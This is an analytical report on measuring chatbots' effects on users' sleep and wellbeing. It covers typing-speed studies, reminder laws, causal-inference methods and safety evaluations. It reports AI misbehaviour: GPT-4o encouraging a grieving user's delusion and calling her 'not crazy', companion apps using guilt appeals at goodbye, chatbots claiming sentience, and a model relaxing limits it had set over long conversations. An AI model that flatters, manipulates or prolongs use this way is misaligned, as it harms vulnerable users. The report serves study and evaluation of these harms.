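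Here *y* is the time for one keystroke, *α* is a constant, each *f* is a separate effect estimated from the data, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The term for the key is necessary because capital letters take longer to type than lowercase ones. For clicks, the model instead adjusted for the position of the result and the type of query. The model can separate the effects of time of day and time awake because the sample is large enough to include some people who search at unusual hours, so the two don't always rise together.

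| Influence | Variation in typing time | Variation in click time |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 18% | 23% |
| Time since waking | 19% | 17% |
| Time in bed the night before | 5% | 3% |

The paper's headline figures of 23%, 19% and 5% mix the two measures: the first comes from clicks and the others from typing.

Sleep has the smallest effect of the three influences. In typing, its effect is 12 milliseconds, compared with about 40 for each of the other two. Both measures were fastest after 7 to 7.5 hours in bed. People who spent under six hours in bed typed 2.7% more slowly the next day than those who spent seven to nine, and people who spent over nine typed 4.0% more slowly.

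Irregular bedtimes were more strongly associated with typing speed than short time in bed was. Among people who spent seven to eight hours in bed, those who went to bed at least an hour later than usual typed 7.3% more slowly the next day. Going to bed earlier than usual was associated with a difference of only 0.5%. These results are encouraging for a timing monitor because a late last message might be informative even when the user can sleep in.

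People typed 4.8% slower the day after two consecutive nights with under six hours of sleep, compared with 1.2% slower after a single short night. After two short nights, their typing took six days to return to the level of well-rested users. But they also averaged another 2.5 short nights in the following week, compared with 0.4 for people who had started with two sufficient nights, so some of the slowness on day five, for example, may have come from a short night on day four.

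### Early and late sleepers

The study also found that habitual early sleepers typed most slowly at about 4 a.m. and late sleepers between 6 and 7 a.m., so a monitor shouldn't interpret activity at 3 a.m. the same way for every user.

Althoff and colleagues sorted people by the midpoint of their sleep on free days, with a correction for those who catch up on lost sleep at the weekend:

corrected midpoint = *M* − ½ × (*F* − (5*W* + 2*F*)/7)

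*M* is the midpoint of sleep on free days, *F* is sleep length on free days and *W* is sleep length on work days. If a man sleeps seven hours on work days and nine on free days, his weekly average is about 7.6 hours, so on free days he sleeps about 1.4 hours longer than his average. The formula subtracts half of that difference from his free-day midpoint. If that midpoint is 5:00, the corrected one is 4:17, close to the study's median of 4:42.

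A chatbot provider could try a similar calculation using gaps in use, though with larger errors. It could then measure lateness relative to each person's own night rather than midnight.

### From averages to one person

Althoff and colleagues compared averages over millions of keystrokes. They did not test whether typing could identify which individuals had slept badly, so they report no detection or false alarm rates. With so much data, a difference of one millisecond can be highly statistically significant and still be almost useless for telling whether a particular person slept badly the night before.

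Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a well-rested user's average typing speed varies by 10% from day to day because of the subject, the keyboard or a sore wrist. If two short nights slow the user by 4.8%, the effect is about half the size of the ordinary variation. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal days would correctly flag about 12% of the sleep-deprived ones. If the slowness continued and the days were independent, an average over 25 days would detect it about 77% of the time. But Althoff and colleagues studied runs of one or two short nights, not months of them. After ten weeks of five-and-a-half-hour nights, the novelist's typing could be slower than we would expect from their study, or she could have adjusted.

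The study's sample is another reason for caution, since only 6.1% of the users were female and all of the users owned a fitness band. The researchers left out phones because people type on them so differently, which is a serious gap for a chatbot that many people use in bed. The study was also observational, so illness, for example, could shorten someone's night and slow their typing the next day without the lost sleep causing the slower typing.

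A chatbot could collect far more typing from each person than Bing did. The Bing data average about 2,160 keystrokes per user over 18 months, or about 430 words, which a talkative chatbot user types in an evening.

A provider would first have to record the keystrokes. Bing received them as a by-product of its search suggestions, but a chatbot needs only the finished message. The time between the end of a reply and the user's next message is a poor substitute, because it also includes reading, thinking and taking breaks. Pasted text and voice input would make it even less reliable.

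Counting spelling mistakes is an easier alternative, since the provider already has the text. Althoff and colleagues measured spelling errors and backspace use, and found similar but noisier patterns. On a phone, autocorrect would hide many of the errors.

Typing speed also depends on the time of day. In January the novelist types at ten in the evening, and in June she is still typing at one in the morning. By the study's estimates, she would type more slowly at one even after a good night's sleep. To isolate the effect of lost sleep, a monitor would have to compare her typing at the same hour in both months, but she doesn't type at one in the morning in January.

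Stress and alcohol use are even harder to detect than sleep loss. Althoff and colleagues note that earlier, much smaller studies used device interactions to look for stress and alertness, and one of them linked less sleep to shorter spans of attention in 40 people. The Bing study measured neither stress nor drinking. Slow, error-filled typing late in the evening could come from alcohol, poor sleep or a cracked screen.

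Usage times are of little use for detecting stress unless stress affects when someone chats. A stressed user might start opening the app at lunch as well as after work, but so might someone who has found that it can plan dinners. A timing monitor could not tell the two apart without reading what they wrote.

Keystroke timing is distinctive enough that researchers have used it to confirm people's identity. A monitor could therefore use it to tell a mother's typing from her son's on a shared account. But this would mean collecting identifying data from every user to estimate how well some of them sleep, which seems a large intrusion on privacy for so weak a signal.

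### Reminders that depend on hours of use

Providers and lawmakers have so far preferred the simpler approach of showing a reminder after a certain amount of use, which doesn't require a baseline or an estimate of sleep.

ChatGPT suggests breaks to all users during long sessions. When OpenAI launched these suggestions, it said it would keep adjusting their timing.

Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes two optional controls in Claude. A break reminder appears after a daily total of use that the user has chosen. For quiet hours, the user picks days and times, and if they open Claude then, they see a reminder that they had set that time aside. In both cases, the user can keep using Claude by choosing "Continue".

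Since July 2026, Claude has also offered a monthly recap that includes the user's most active day and peak hour, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). Anthropic's *Reflect with Claude* says users can look back up to 12 months and that a view of total time is coming. A peak hour could easily miss the novelist's drift. If she does most of her writing at ten, her peak stays at ten while her last message moves past one. According to Anthropic, Claude produces the recap only when the user opens its page. It therefore reaches people who are already curious about their habits.

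Three laws now require certain services to show reminders. One is the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, which the governor approved on October 13, 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, operators must by default show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, but only to users they know to be minors. The notice must remind these users to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human.

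New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) uses the same interval to remind users of an AI companion that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though this is required no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The law covers adults as well as minors and does not require operators to suggest a break. It took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

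China's rules go further. Under Article 18 of the Interim Measures on human-like AI services, providers must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. The measures came into force on July 15, 2026, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. The law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) has published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

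Sources differ on which users the two-hour reminder protects. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents it as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence. However, City-Yuwa's translation puts the duty in a separate sentence without that condition, which suggests it applies to all users.

The same article also requires a provider that finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction to show the user a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI. The Measures don't define these signs, so each provider has to decide what to look for. The notice is also a rather weak remedy, since the late-night user already knows that her writing partner is a machine.

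Some of the other Chinese duties bear more directly on how a chatbot behaves:

- Article 8 forbids pandering to users so heavily that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their relationships with other people.
- Article 10 forbids making addiction or dependence a goal of the service.
- Article 14 requires a mode for minors with limits on time, and lets guardians see a summary of a child's use.
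- Article 19 requires a provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids prolonging the conversation to prevent it.
- Article 23 requires safety assessments to cover how long people use the service.

Article 19 appears to prohibit at least some of the guilt appeals and teasers that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using when users said goodbye. Article 23 could eventually produce useful figures, although average hours of use don't show what time of day people used the apps. The penalties are small for a large company. Latham & Watkins put the highest fine under the Measures at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm.

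The Measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, question-answering tools and educational services that don't offer such interaction. A companion app for the drinking user would probably be covered, but a writing assistant for the novelist might not be, even if it made her lose more sleep.

### The user who is awake at three

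In one hypothetical case, a man used to send his last message at 11 p.m. and his first at 7 a.m. Now he wakes at 3 a.m. every night, talks to a companion app for 15 minutes and goes back to bed. He is an adult and has changed none of the app's settings.

| Rule | What starts the reminder | Would he get one? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Three hours of continuing interaction by a known minor | No |
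| New York | The start of an interaction, then every three hours | Possibly a notice that the app isn't human, but no break reminder |
| China | Each two hours of continuous use | No |
| A long-session reminder like ChatGPT's | A long session | Almost certainly not |
| A daily limit like Claude's | A total that the user has chosen | No, because he hasn't set one |
| Quiet hours like Claude's | Use within a window that the user has chosen | Only if he had set them |

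He could do this every night for a year and spend more than 90 hours on the app without ever having a session close to two hours long. The duration rules would instead flag someone who chats from two until five on a Sunday afternoon and sleeps soundly that night.

The novelist fares only slightly better. If she writes from half past eleven until half past one, a two-hour reminder would appear just as she was closing the app. If she paused for a few minutes, it might not appear at all, because the Chinese Measures don't specify how long a pause must be to restart the count.

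A timing monitor would flag the man at three o'clock within days, because his longest gap in usage has fallen from eight hours to four. But the two gaps in his night still add up to seven and three-quarter hours, so he may be losing very little sleep. The monitor would classify him as a severe case if it used only the longest gap, and would barely detect a change if it used only the total. It would need both figures, and probably his answer to a question about how he is sleeping.

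## Separating the model's influence from the user's own habits

A user who starts opening a companion app at three in the morning may be losing sleep because of the app. He may also open it because he already can't sleep, or because a new medicine wakes him and he is bored. The provider would see the same new, short sessions in all three cases, so a monitor can correctly detect that a user is getting worse but wrongly blame the chatbot.

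### Cause, symptom or both

Psychiatrists meet this problem in patients who are ill and also use chatbots heavily. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, reports three possibilities that Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), considers:

- Heavy use may be a symptom. One of Sarma's patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania.
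- The chatbot may bring on an illness that the person would otherwise never have had, as lack of sleep or some drugs can.
- The chatbot may make an illness start sooner or become more severe in someone already prone to it.

Poor sleep and long chats can easily reinforce each other, with a bad night leading to a long chat, which leads to a worse night. Knowing which came first helps only a little, because a chatbot that didn't start the insomnia can still prolong it.

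Even a study designed to test influence in both directions can produce mixed results. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When a single question measured loneliness, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The apparent direction depended on the measure, and a provider that guesses at sleep from timestamps has a cruder measure than either of these. Folk and Dunn also urge caution about their findings because the analysis was exploratory.

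### A new psychosis after sleepless nights

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who understood how language models work. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had no history of psychosis or mania.

She began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy".

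In her chat logs, ChatGPT warned that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed online traces of him, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life", and reassured her that she was "not crazy". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

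She recovered on antipsychotic medication but fell ill again three months later.

| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | A 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Limited sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Taking it again after a break |
| Antipsychotic | Not yet prescribed | Stopped after she left hospital |
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, which encouraged the belief | GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" |

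Her clinicians would not conclude that ChatGPT caused her psychosis. They suggest that its role might be "more coincidental than causal", because the second episode arose largely without its encouragement. But they also say that in the first episode it "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. These judgments are compatible, because the replies helped shape what she believed, but after two nights without sleep she might have become ill that week anyway, perhaps with a different delusion.

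Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a symptom sometimes stop the drug, see whether the symptom goes away, and watch for its return if the patient resumes the drug. Ms. A's history resembles that test, but too much changed at once to isolate one cause. In hospital, her doctors withheld the stimulant and started an antipsychotic. Before the relapse, she was back on the stimulant, off the antipsychotic, using a chatbot heavily, and short of sleep again.

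### Long hours, cannabis and steroids

*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man whose earlier psychosis had been linked to cannabis and anabolic steroids. He called the police from a hotel because he believed "unseen forces" were targeting him over his freelance work with AI. His father said the man was using cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone, and laboratory tests pointed to cannabis and steroids. The father also said his son had been sleeping very little because he was working longer and longer hours with AI.

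Caldwell and Ho attribute the illness mainly to the drugs, but they think AI use probably made it worse. The patient felt he had to keep working with AI even when it meant losing sleep, and they suggest that this may have created a "positive feedback loop".

Ms. A's doctors read what the chatbot told her. The report on the man quotes no replies, so readers can't tell whether a chatbot urged him on or he drove himself. The suspected loop could arise from the hours of use alone. If a model had only answered his questions, less flattering replies would not have helped him much, but a limit on night-time use might have. The chatbot's provider could have seen his hours increase, but would have known about the steroids only if he had mentioned them.

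In both the Raine and Nelson suits, the parties disagree about how much a chatbot added to troubles that had other possible causes.

### Four methods

A provider has four main ways to estimate the chatbot's share.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Score the replies apart from the user's messages | Transcripts and a classifier that people have checked | Replies that push in a direction also move the user that way |
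| Replay the conversation with a reference model | Transcripts, any stored memories and a second model | The reference model doesn't have the same habit |
| Compare users before and after a model update | Dated records from both periods, ideally with some users who kept the old model | Nothing else changed at the same time |
| Randomly assign users to model versions | At least two versions, many users and an outcome worth measuring | Dropout doesn't differ between the groups in a way that matters |

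### Scoring who leads and who follows

A provider could apply the scoring method to the novelist by collecting every message in which she mentions stopping for the night, and the chatbot's replies. If 60 of 100 replies propose another scene, the chatbot is pushing against her stated wish, whereas if it proposes scenes only when she asks, it is following her lead.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, did something similar with 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They defined 28 codes, some for users and some for chatbots, such as "user expresses romantic interest" or "chatbot claims to be sentient". A language model scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot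 was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

The romantic replies could be mirroring. The claims of sentience are more informative, because the chatbot was adding something of its own. Neither figure measures how the replies affected the user. Moore and colleagues also found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to write such messages and to stay.

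The scoring is imperfect. The model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of a test sample. When two researchers read all 133 messages it marked as violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82. A classifier for something as mild as "suggests one more scene" would need its own checks and might do worse.

Missing context from outside the chat can also lead to the wrong conclusion. If the novelist had once told the chatbot in another conversation, "Don't let me stop before the chapter's done," every nudge would be following her instructions, even though the chatbot would appear to be leading her.

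### Replaying the conversation with another model

A replay asks what a different model would have written to the same person at the same moment. Suppose the provider takes 200 of the novelist's messages about stopping, each with the conversation up to that point, and has a reference model answer them. If her chatbot proposed another scene 120 times and the reference model does so 50 times, the difference of 35 percentage points comes from the choice of model, since she wrote the same words to both. (The numbers are invented.)

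This comparison is valid for only one reply at a time. If the reference model had told her to go to bed, she might have gone, and the rest of the transcript would not exist. The provider can continue the conversation with a simulated user, but the result will then reflect the simulated user's behavior rather than hers. The earlier transcript also contains her own chatbot's replies, and the reference model may imitate their habits. If both models learned the same habit from user ratings, the difference between them will be close to zero however much sleep she loses.

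No published study seems to replay a real user's months of conversation. In the nearest work, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 answered the same 100 prompts. A language model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each answer encouraged a relationship with the user, for example through simulated emotion. The ratings rose by almost one point per release year. A 2025 chatbot would therefore look pushier when compared with a reference model from 2023 than with one from 2025.

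### Before and after an update

When a provider replaces a model, it changes the replies for many people at once while their jobs, babies and prescriptions stay much the same on average. If some users keep the old model for a while, the provider can subtract whatever else was going on:

effect = (change among updated users) − (change among users who kept the old model)

Suppose the last message of the night moves 20 minutes later among users who received the updated model and five minutes later among the others, perhaps because the evenings are getting lighter. The estimated effect of the update is then the difference, 15 minutes.

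The subtraction works best if the provider decides who gets the update first. When users choose for themselves, enthusiasts tend to switch early, and their bedtimes may already have been getting later. The old model also has to stay in use long enough for a slow drift in bedtimes to show. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days, which was too soon to detect such a drift.

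Outside researchers have an even harder time separating the model's influence from the user's habits. Most of the messages that Moore and colleagues collected came from GPT-4o, and too few came from GPT-5 to compare the two models. In *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long study of Character.AI users, the researchers had no access to the platform's internal changes, so they couldn't tell whether a different model had affected the results.

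### Random assignment to model versions

Random assignment deals with reverse causation. If chance decides who gets which version of the model, both groups will have roughly equal numbers of insomniacs, so a later difference in sleep is probably due to the version.

Kirk and colleagues ran the closest published experiment. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, varying in warmth, by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

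In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people with the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness over the month when conversations ended, and more intention to seek AI companionship in future. First-session ratings therefore overstated how much people would enjoy the warmer versions later, which is a reason to worry about training on such ratings.

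The warmth made no detectable difference to average emotional health. The experiment did not treat sleep as a separate outcome, and the fixed sessions would have hidden much of any effect on it. The late-night user's problem is that she keeps going at half past one, and participants in this experiment did not have to decide whether to stop.

### The study of 981 ChatGPT users

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, let people chat for as long as they liked. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation:

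| | Options |
|---|---|
| Form | Text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice |
| Conversation | Any topic, a set personal topic or a set non-personal topic |

Weekly questionnaires measured loneliness, time and contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes harm.

The differences between conditions were small. At equal usage, people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, by 0.03 to 0.11 points on four- or five-point scales. Heavy use of the neutral voice reversed some of this advantage. People in the personal-topics condition were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those in the open-conversation condition.

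The clearer pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But participants chose their own hours, so this result is observational even though the trial was randomised. Lonely people may simply have chatted longer. Across all participants, loneliness and contact with others both fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't rule out other causes such as the holidays.

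Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes. Over 28 days, average use totals about two and a half hours, which the novelist could spend in one or two evenings, so the trial is weak evidence about people like her. It also lost many participants. Of the 2,539 who enrolled, 981 completed it.

The study collected no device data on sleep, and no data on heart rate, stress hormones, drinking or the time of day people chatted. Its only question about sleep was one of the 11 statements in the scale for problematic use: "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of the chatbot." Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the answer with the other ten. To answer, users had to judge for themselves what caused their lost sleep, which is what a trial should find out. One of the topics assigned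 to the non-personal group was how to reduce screen time and sleep better.

The researchers ran classifiers on every reply, including one that detected whether the chatbot encouraged excessive use at the expense of real-world responsibilities. That classifier would be useful for a monitor because it measures something close to what a provider would want to know about the novelist's writing partner.

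### A year of companion use

*Living with AI Companions* covers a much longer period of ordinary use than the trial does. But nobody assigned its participants to a chatbot, and none of its six questions about well-being is about sleep.

Its main result, a small indirect link between initial chatbot use and well-being a year later, is weaker than the headline link between continued use and lower well-being might suggest. After the researchers controlled for well-being at the start and chatbot use at the end, use at the start had no significant direct link to later well-being. The significant link was indirect, through use at the end. By this route, a user who began one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would be expected to end up only about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being.

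The final survey measured both use and well-being, so unhappy people may have been turning to the chatbot more at that point. The researchers partly tested this by replacing final use with simulated values for earlier in the year. The link between use and well-being stayed negative but was weaker for earlier values. We would expect this if low mood increases current use, but also if only recent use does harm.

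Observational data of this kind can show that a pattern exists under real conditions, how large it is, and sometimes which change came first. They can also be evidence against strong claims. If heavy use usually led to a collapse in well-being within a year, a study like this would probably have found a much larger link, although it may have lost contact with the people who fared worst. Observational data can't show how the same people would have felt without the chatbot. A provider needs an experiment for that, and the experiments so far have involved much less chatting.

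### The dilution problem

Both kinds of study report averages, which may barely change even when a few people are severely harmed. Suppose a new model version makes 2% of users lose an hour of sleep a night (the 2% comes from an experiment in the section on testing the model). Average sleep then falls by 2% of an hour, or 72 seconds.

The number of users that an experiment needs depends on the square of the shift. For a standard test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the rule is roughly:

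users per group = 15.7 / (average shift in standard deviations)²

If the share of affected users is *p*, the average shift is *p* times the individual effect, so the required sample size grows by a factor of 1/*p*². If 2% of users are affected, the factor is 1/0.02² = 2,500. The table assumes that users' average sleep has a standard deviation of one hour.

| Share of users affected | Fall in average sleep | Users needed per group |
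|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 minutes | 16 |
| 20% | 12 minutes | 390 |
| 2% | 72 seconds | 39,000 |
| 0.2% | 7 seconds | 3.9 million |

A large provider could easily find 78,000 users for a test based on timestamps, but it would be much harder to find that many who wear sleep trackers and agree to share the data.

Because of dilution, a small average effect in a published study doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of warmth on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. An average fall of 0.05 could mean that 2% of people each got worse by 2.5 standard deviations, which would be catastrophic for them. The ChatGPT trial is even less informative about sleep. If 2% of its participants had moved from 1 to 5 on the sleep statement and kept their other answers the same, the average score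 for problematic use would have risen by only 0.007 points.

An average also can't distinguish between 2% of users losing an hour of sleep and everyone losing 72 seconds, perhaps because the new version writes slightly longer replies. It therefore makes sense to count the users who change a lot. Suppose a provider compares each user's bedtime with that user's own baseline, and the changes have a standard deviation of 24 minutes. Detecting the 72-second shift in the average would take about 6,300 users per group. Counting the users whose bedtime moved more than 40 minutes later would take about 3,700 per group, because the share would be 6.5% with the new version and 5% with the old one.

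Kirk and colleagues found harm of this kind even though the average did not change. They looked for participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. The warmer versions produced about one more case per 23 people than the colder ones. Among people who had warm versions and discussed emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. These cases were identified from patterns in questionnaire answers and are not diagnoses.

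Even a perfect experiment can't show for certain whether the model changed a particular user's habits. In the bedtime example, 6.5% of users with the new version shifted their bedtime by more than 40 minutes, but 5% would have done so anyway. If the novelist is among the 6.5%, the chance that the new version caused her shift is about 23% (1.5 divided by 6.5). Her transcripts could raise or lower that estimate, so a provider would want to score her replies as well as run the trial.

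### Looking where harm is more likely

If a provider can find a subgroup in which 20% of users are affected instead of 2%, it needs about 390 people per study group instead of 39,000. Two observational results hint at where to look. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. In the ChatGPT trial, people who had used companion chatbots before scored higher on dependence.

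The most useful groupings require sensitive information. Ms. A's risk factors included depression, a prescribed stimulant, lost sleep and a self-described tendency towards "magical thinking". The man in the second case had a history of drug-induced psychosis. Most of this information is in medical records rather than chat logs, and a provider that inferred it from conversations would be creating health data about people who may never have agreed to that.

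Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, according to López González. Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that could identify people in an acute crisis, so that companies could restrict access or, for children, alert parents. If such markers worked without the medical records, a provider could use them on many more users, but it would still have to test them on those users. Signs that distinguish severely ill patients from one another may not detect milder problems, such as tiredness, in other people.

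Searching many groups also produces false discoveries. A provider that tested 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% level would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect" even if the model harmed nobody. The provider should name the groups before looking at the results and test any surprising finding again on new users.

A provider can't ethically assign half of a vulnerable group to a version that it believes will harm them, but it can give the remedy to a randomly chosen half first. Among users who often write past midnight, for example, half could get a version that doesn't propose another scene after they mention going to bed, while the rest keep the current version for a few more weeks. If the first half begin to log off earlier than the rest, the old replies were probably part of what kept them up.

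## Testing the model itself, including for hidden aims

A provider can also test a chatbot directly, without waiting for users' bedtimes to change. It has a language model play the novelist and scores the chatbot's replies. This puts nobody at risk, and the provider can simulate the same evening hundreds of times. It also avoids the dilution problem, because the provider can make every simulated user vulnerable instead of one in 50.

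AI developers already run tests of this kind and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The tests cover subjects such as suicide and emotional dependence, but no published test appears to measure whether a chatbot keeps people up late.

### How the tests work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes the procedure:

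1. Policy experts write a specification of a user's character, goals and tactics.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the user's messages to fit that specification.
3. Anthropic grades each conversation against a rubric for the risk in question.
4. The score is the share of conversations in which Claude behaved appropriately throughout.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes similar tests, in which the conversation develops in response to ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance by checking for replies that break its policies on what it calls unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT.

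| Test | Model | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Claude Mythos 5.1, no system prompt | Conversations | 60% (± 14) |
| Suicide and self-harm | Claude Fable 5.1 on Claude.ai | Conversations | 94% (± 7) |
| Self-harm | GPT-5.5 Instant | Replies | 91.3% |
| Mental health | GPT-5.5 Instant | Replies | 99.9% |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-5.5 Instant | Replies | 96.3% |

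The two companies' scores aren't comparable, because one counts whole conversations and the other counts single replies. If every conversation had ten replies and failures occurred at random, a score of 91.3% on single replies would mean that only 40% of conversations had no failures. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's score of 60% on whole conversations would mean that about 95% of replies were acceptable. Neither company gives the length of these conversations, so outsiders can't convert the scores properly.

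A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's own system prompt accounts for the increase from 60% to 94%. A small company that built the drinking user's companion app on Claude would have to write its own, and Anthropic encourages such developers to add comparable safeguards. Both Claude figures exclude the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

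The new model still shows the gap between single messages and conversations that Anthropic found in its 2025 models. Without a system prompt, it gave a harmless response to 99.3% of single messages that posed a risk of suicide or self-harm. But Anthropic's reviewers noticed that in long conversations it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

These tests are too coarse to detect a slight habit. Anthropic's new model scored 60% and its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 54%, but the margin of error is 14 points, about what 50 independent conversations would give, so Anthropic can't tell whether the improvement is real. OpenAI's emotional reliance score fell from 99.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 96.3%. The share of bad replies therefore rose about sevenfold, but the change was not statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users.

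People who read the transcripts can notice subtler behaviour than the scores show. Anthropic's experts found that the new Claude sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help and mildly amplified earlier bad experiences with crisis services. Anthropic considers this undesirable, even though the same replies discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. The stressed user's chatbot does much the same when she talks about her manager, so a similar review could probably find this behaviour if someone wrote a test about difficult managers.

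### Sleep, alcohol and separate sessions

None of these tests covers sleep. The test closest to the case of the drinking user is a set of requests about illegal substances, on which recent Claude models have done slightly worse. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of single harmful requests of all kinds, compared with 96.3% for Claude Opus 5, and illegal substances accounted for most of the gap. In one example, Claude refused to name an injection dose but then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports another slight fall, again mainly on illegal substances.

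But those requests come from someone who wants dangerous information, whereas the drinking user asks only for company, and his drink is legal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test on age-restricted goods, which presumably covers alcohol, but only for users under 18.

Disordered eating is the other subject obviously linked to the body. Anthropic scores single messages about it and has experts read the longer conversations. In these evaluations, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to volunteer a daily calorie figure to someone who described bingeing or purging. It was also less likely to promise to always be available, which might matter to the man who opens a companion app at three every morning.

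OpenAI has come closest to testing across separate sessions. Its tests for Astra include difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also ran them with "safety context", which combines warning signs from different conversations, much as the safety summaries do. Astra improved on every set. These tests measure how well ChatGPT recognises a user who is already in danger, but a test for slow influence would have to measure whether ChatGPT was making the user's condition worse.

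Anthropic does simulate several weeks in one test, though for a different purpose. It instructs a safeguard-free version of Claude to run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Simulated users would also be a problem in a test of lost sleep, because a language model playing the novelist doesn't get tired between eight and half past one, and she goes to bed whenever the model writes that she does.

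Even the words of a simulated user may be unrealistic. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Simulations* that safety tests for mental health rely mainly on small simulated sets, and that nobody knows how closely the language in these sets resembles real use. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point is fair.

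No published test seems to measure a chatbot's effect on a user's body. Existing tests grade text. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, grades answers to health questions but doesn't track what happens to the people who read them.

### A test for the late-night user

In Anthropic's tests of harmful requests, the simulated user gradually tries to steer Claude towards something harmful. A test for slow influence would reverse the roles. The simulated novelist would try to stop writing, and the tester would measure whether the chatbot steered her back.

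Such a test would not be hard to build. The simulated novelist could mention in every session that she ought to go to bed. The test would run for 60 sessions, and the chatbot would keep its memory between sessions, as it does for real users. The tester would count how often the chatbot proposed another scene after she mentioned bed, and compare the first ten sessions with the last ten. A rise would show that the chatbot's habit was growing as it learned about her.

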